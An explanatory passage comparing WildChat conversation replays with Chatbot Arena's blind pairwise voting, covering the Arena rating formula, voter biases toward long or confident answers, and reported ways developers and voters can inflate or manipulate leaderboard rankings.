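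WildChat only partly solves this problem. Anyone can rerun the replays, but only a developer can check them against private traffic, and so far OpenAI has done this only for its own models. An outsider who uses WildChat to test another company's model has to assume it works equally well for that model.

### New prompts and votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023, collects new conversations instead of replaying old ones. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into ratings, with the chance that model A beats model B given by

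$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes.

This approach doesn't need an answer key or a grader, and the prompts change with people's interests. Anyone can see the rankings, and the votes come from people outside the AI companies. A vote also records a person's preference, which old benchmark scores only partly predict.

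However, people don't always prefer the better answer. They may vote for a confident falsehood that a grader would flag over an honest "I don't know". They also tend to prefer longer and more neatly formatted replies. The site introduced an adjustment for length and formatting in 2024, but it can't adjust for errors that visitors don't notice. Visitors choose to take part, and many like testing chatbots, so their prompts may differ from those of ordinary users.

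Developers can also inflate their ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. Voters can cheat too, because they can often recognise an anonymous model by its style. In a 2025 experiment on an offline copy of the site, researchers estimated that an attacker could change the rankings with about a thousand votes.

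Each new model also needs new votes. If one model wins 52% of its comparisons with another, its lead over 50% reaches twice the standard error after about 2,500 votes. Replays need no new work from users, so a developer can test every version of a model on the same conversations before anyone outside the company uses it.
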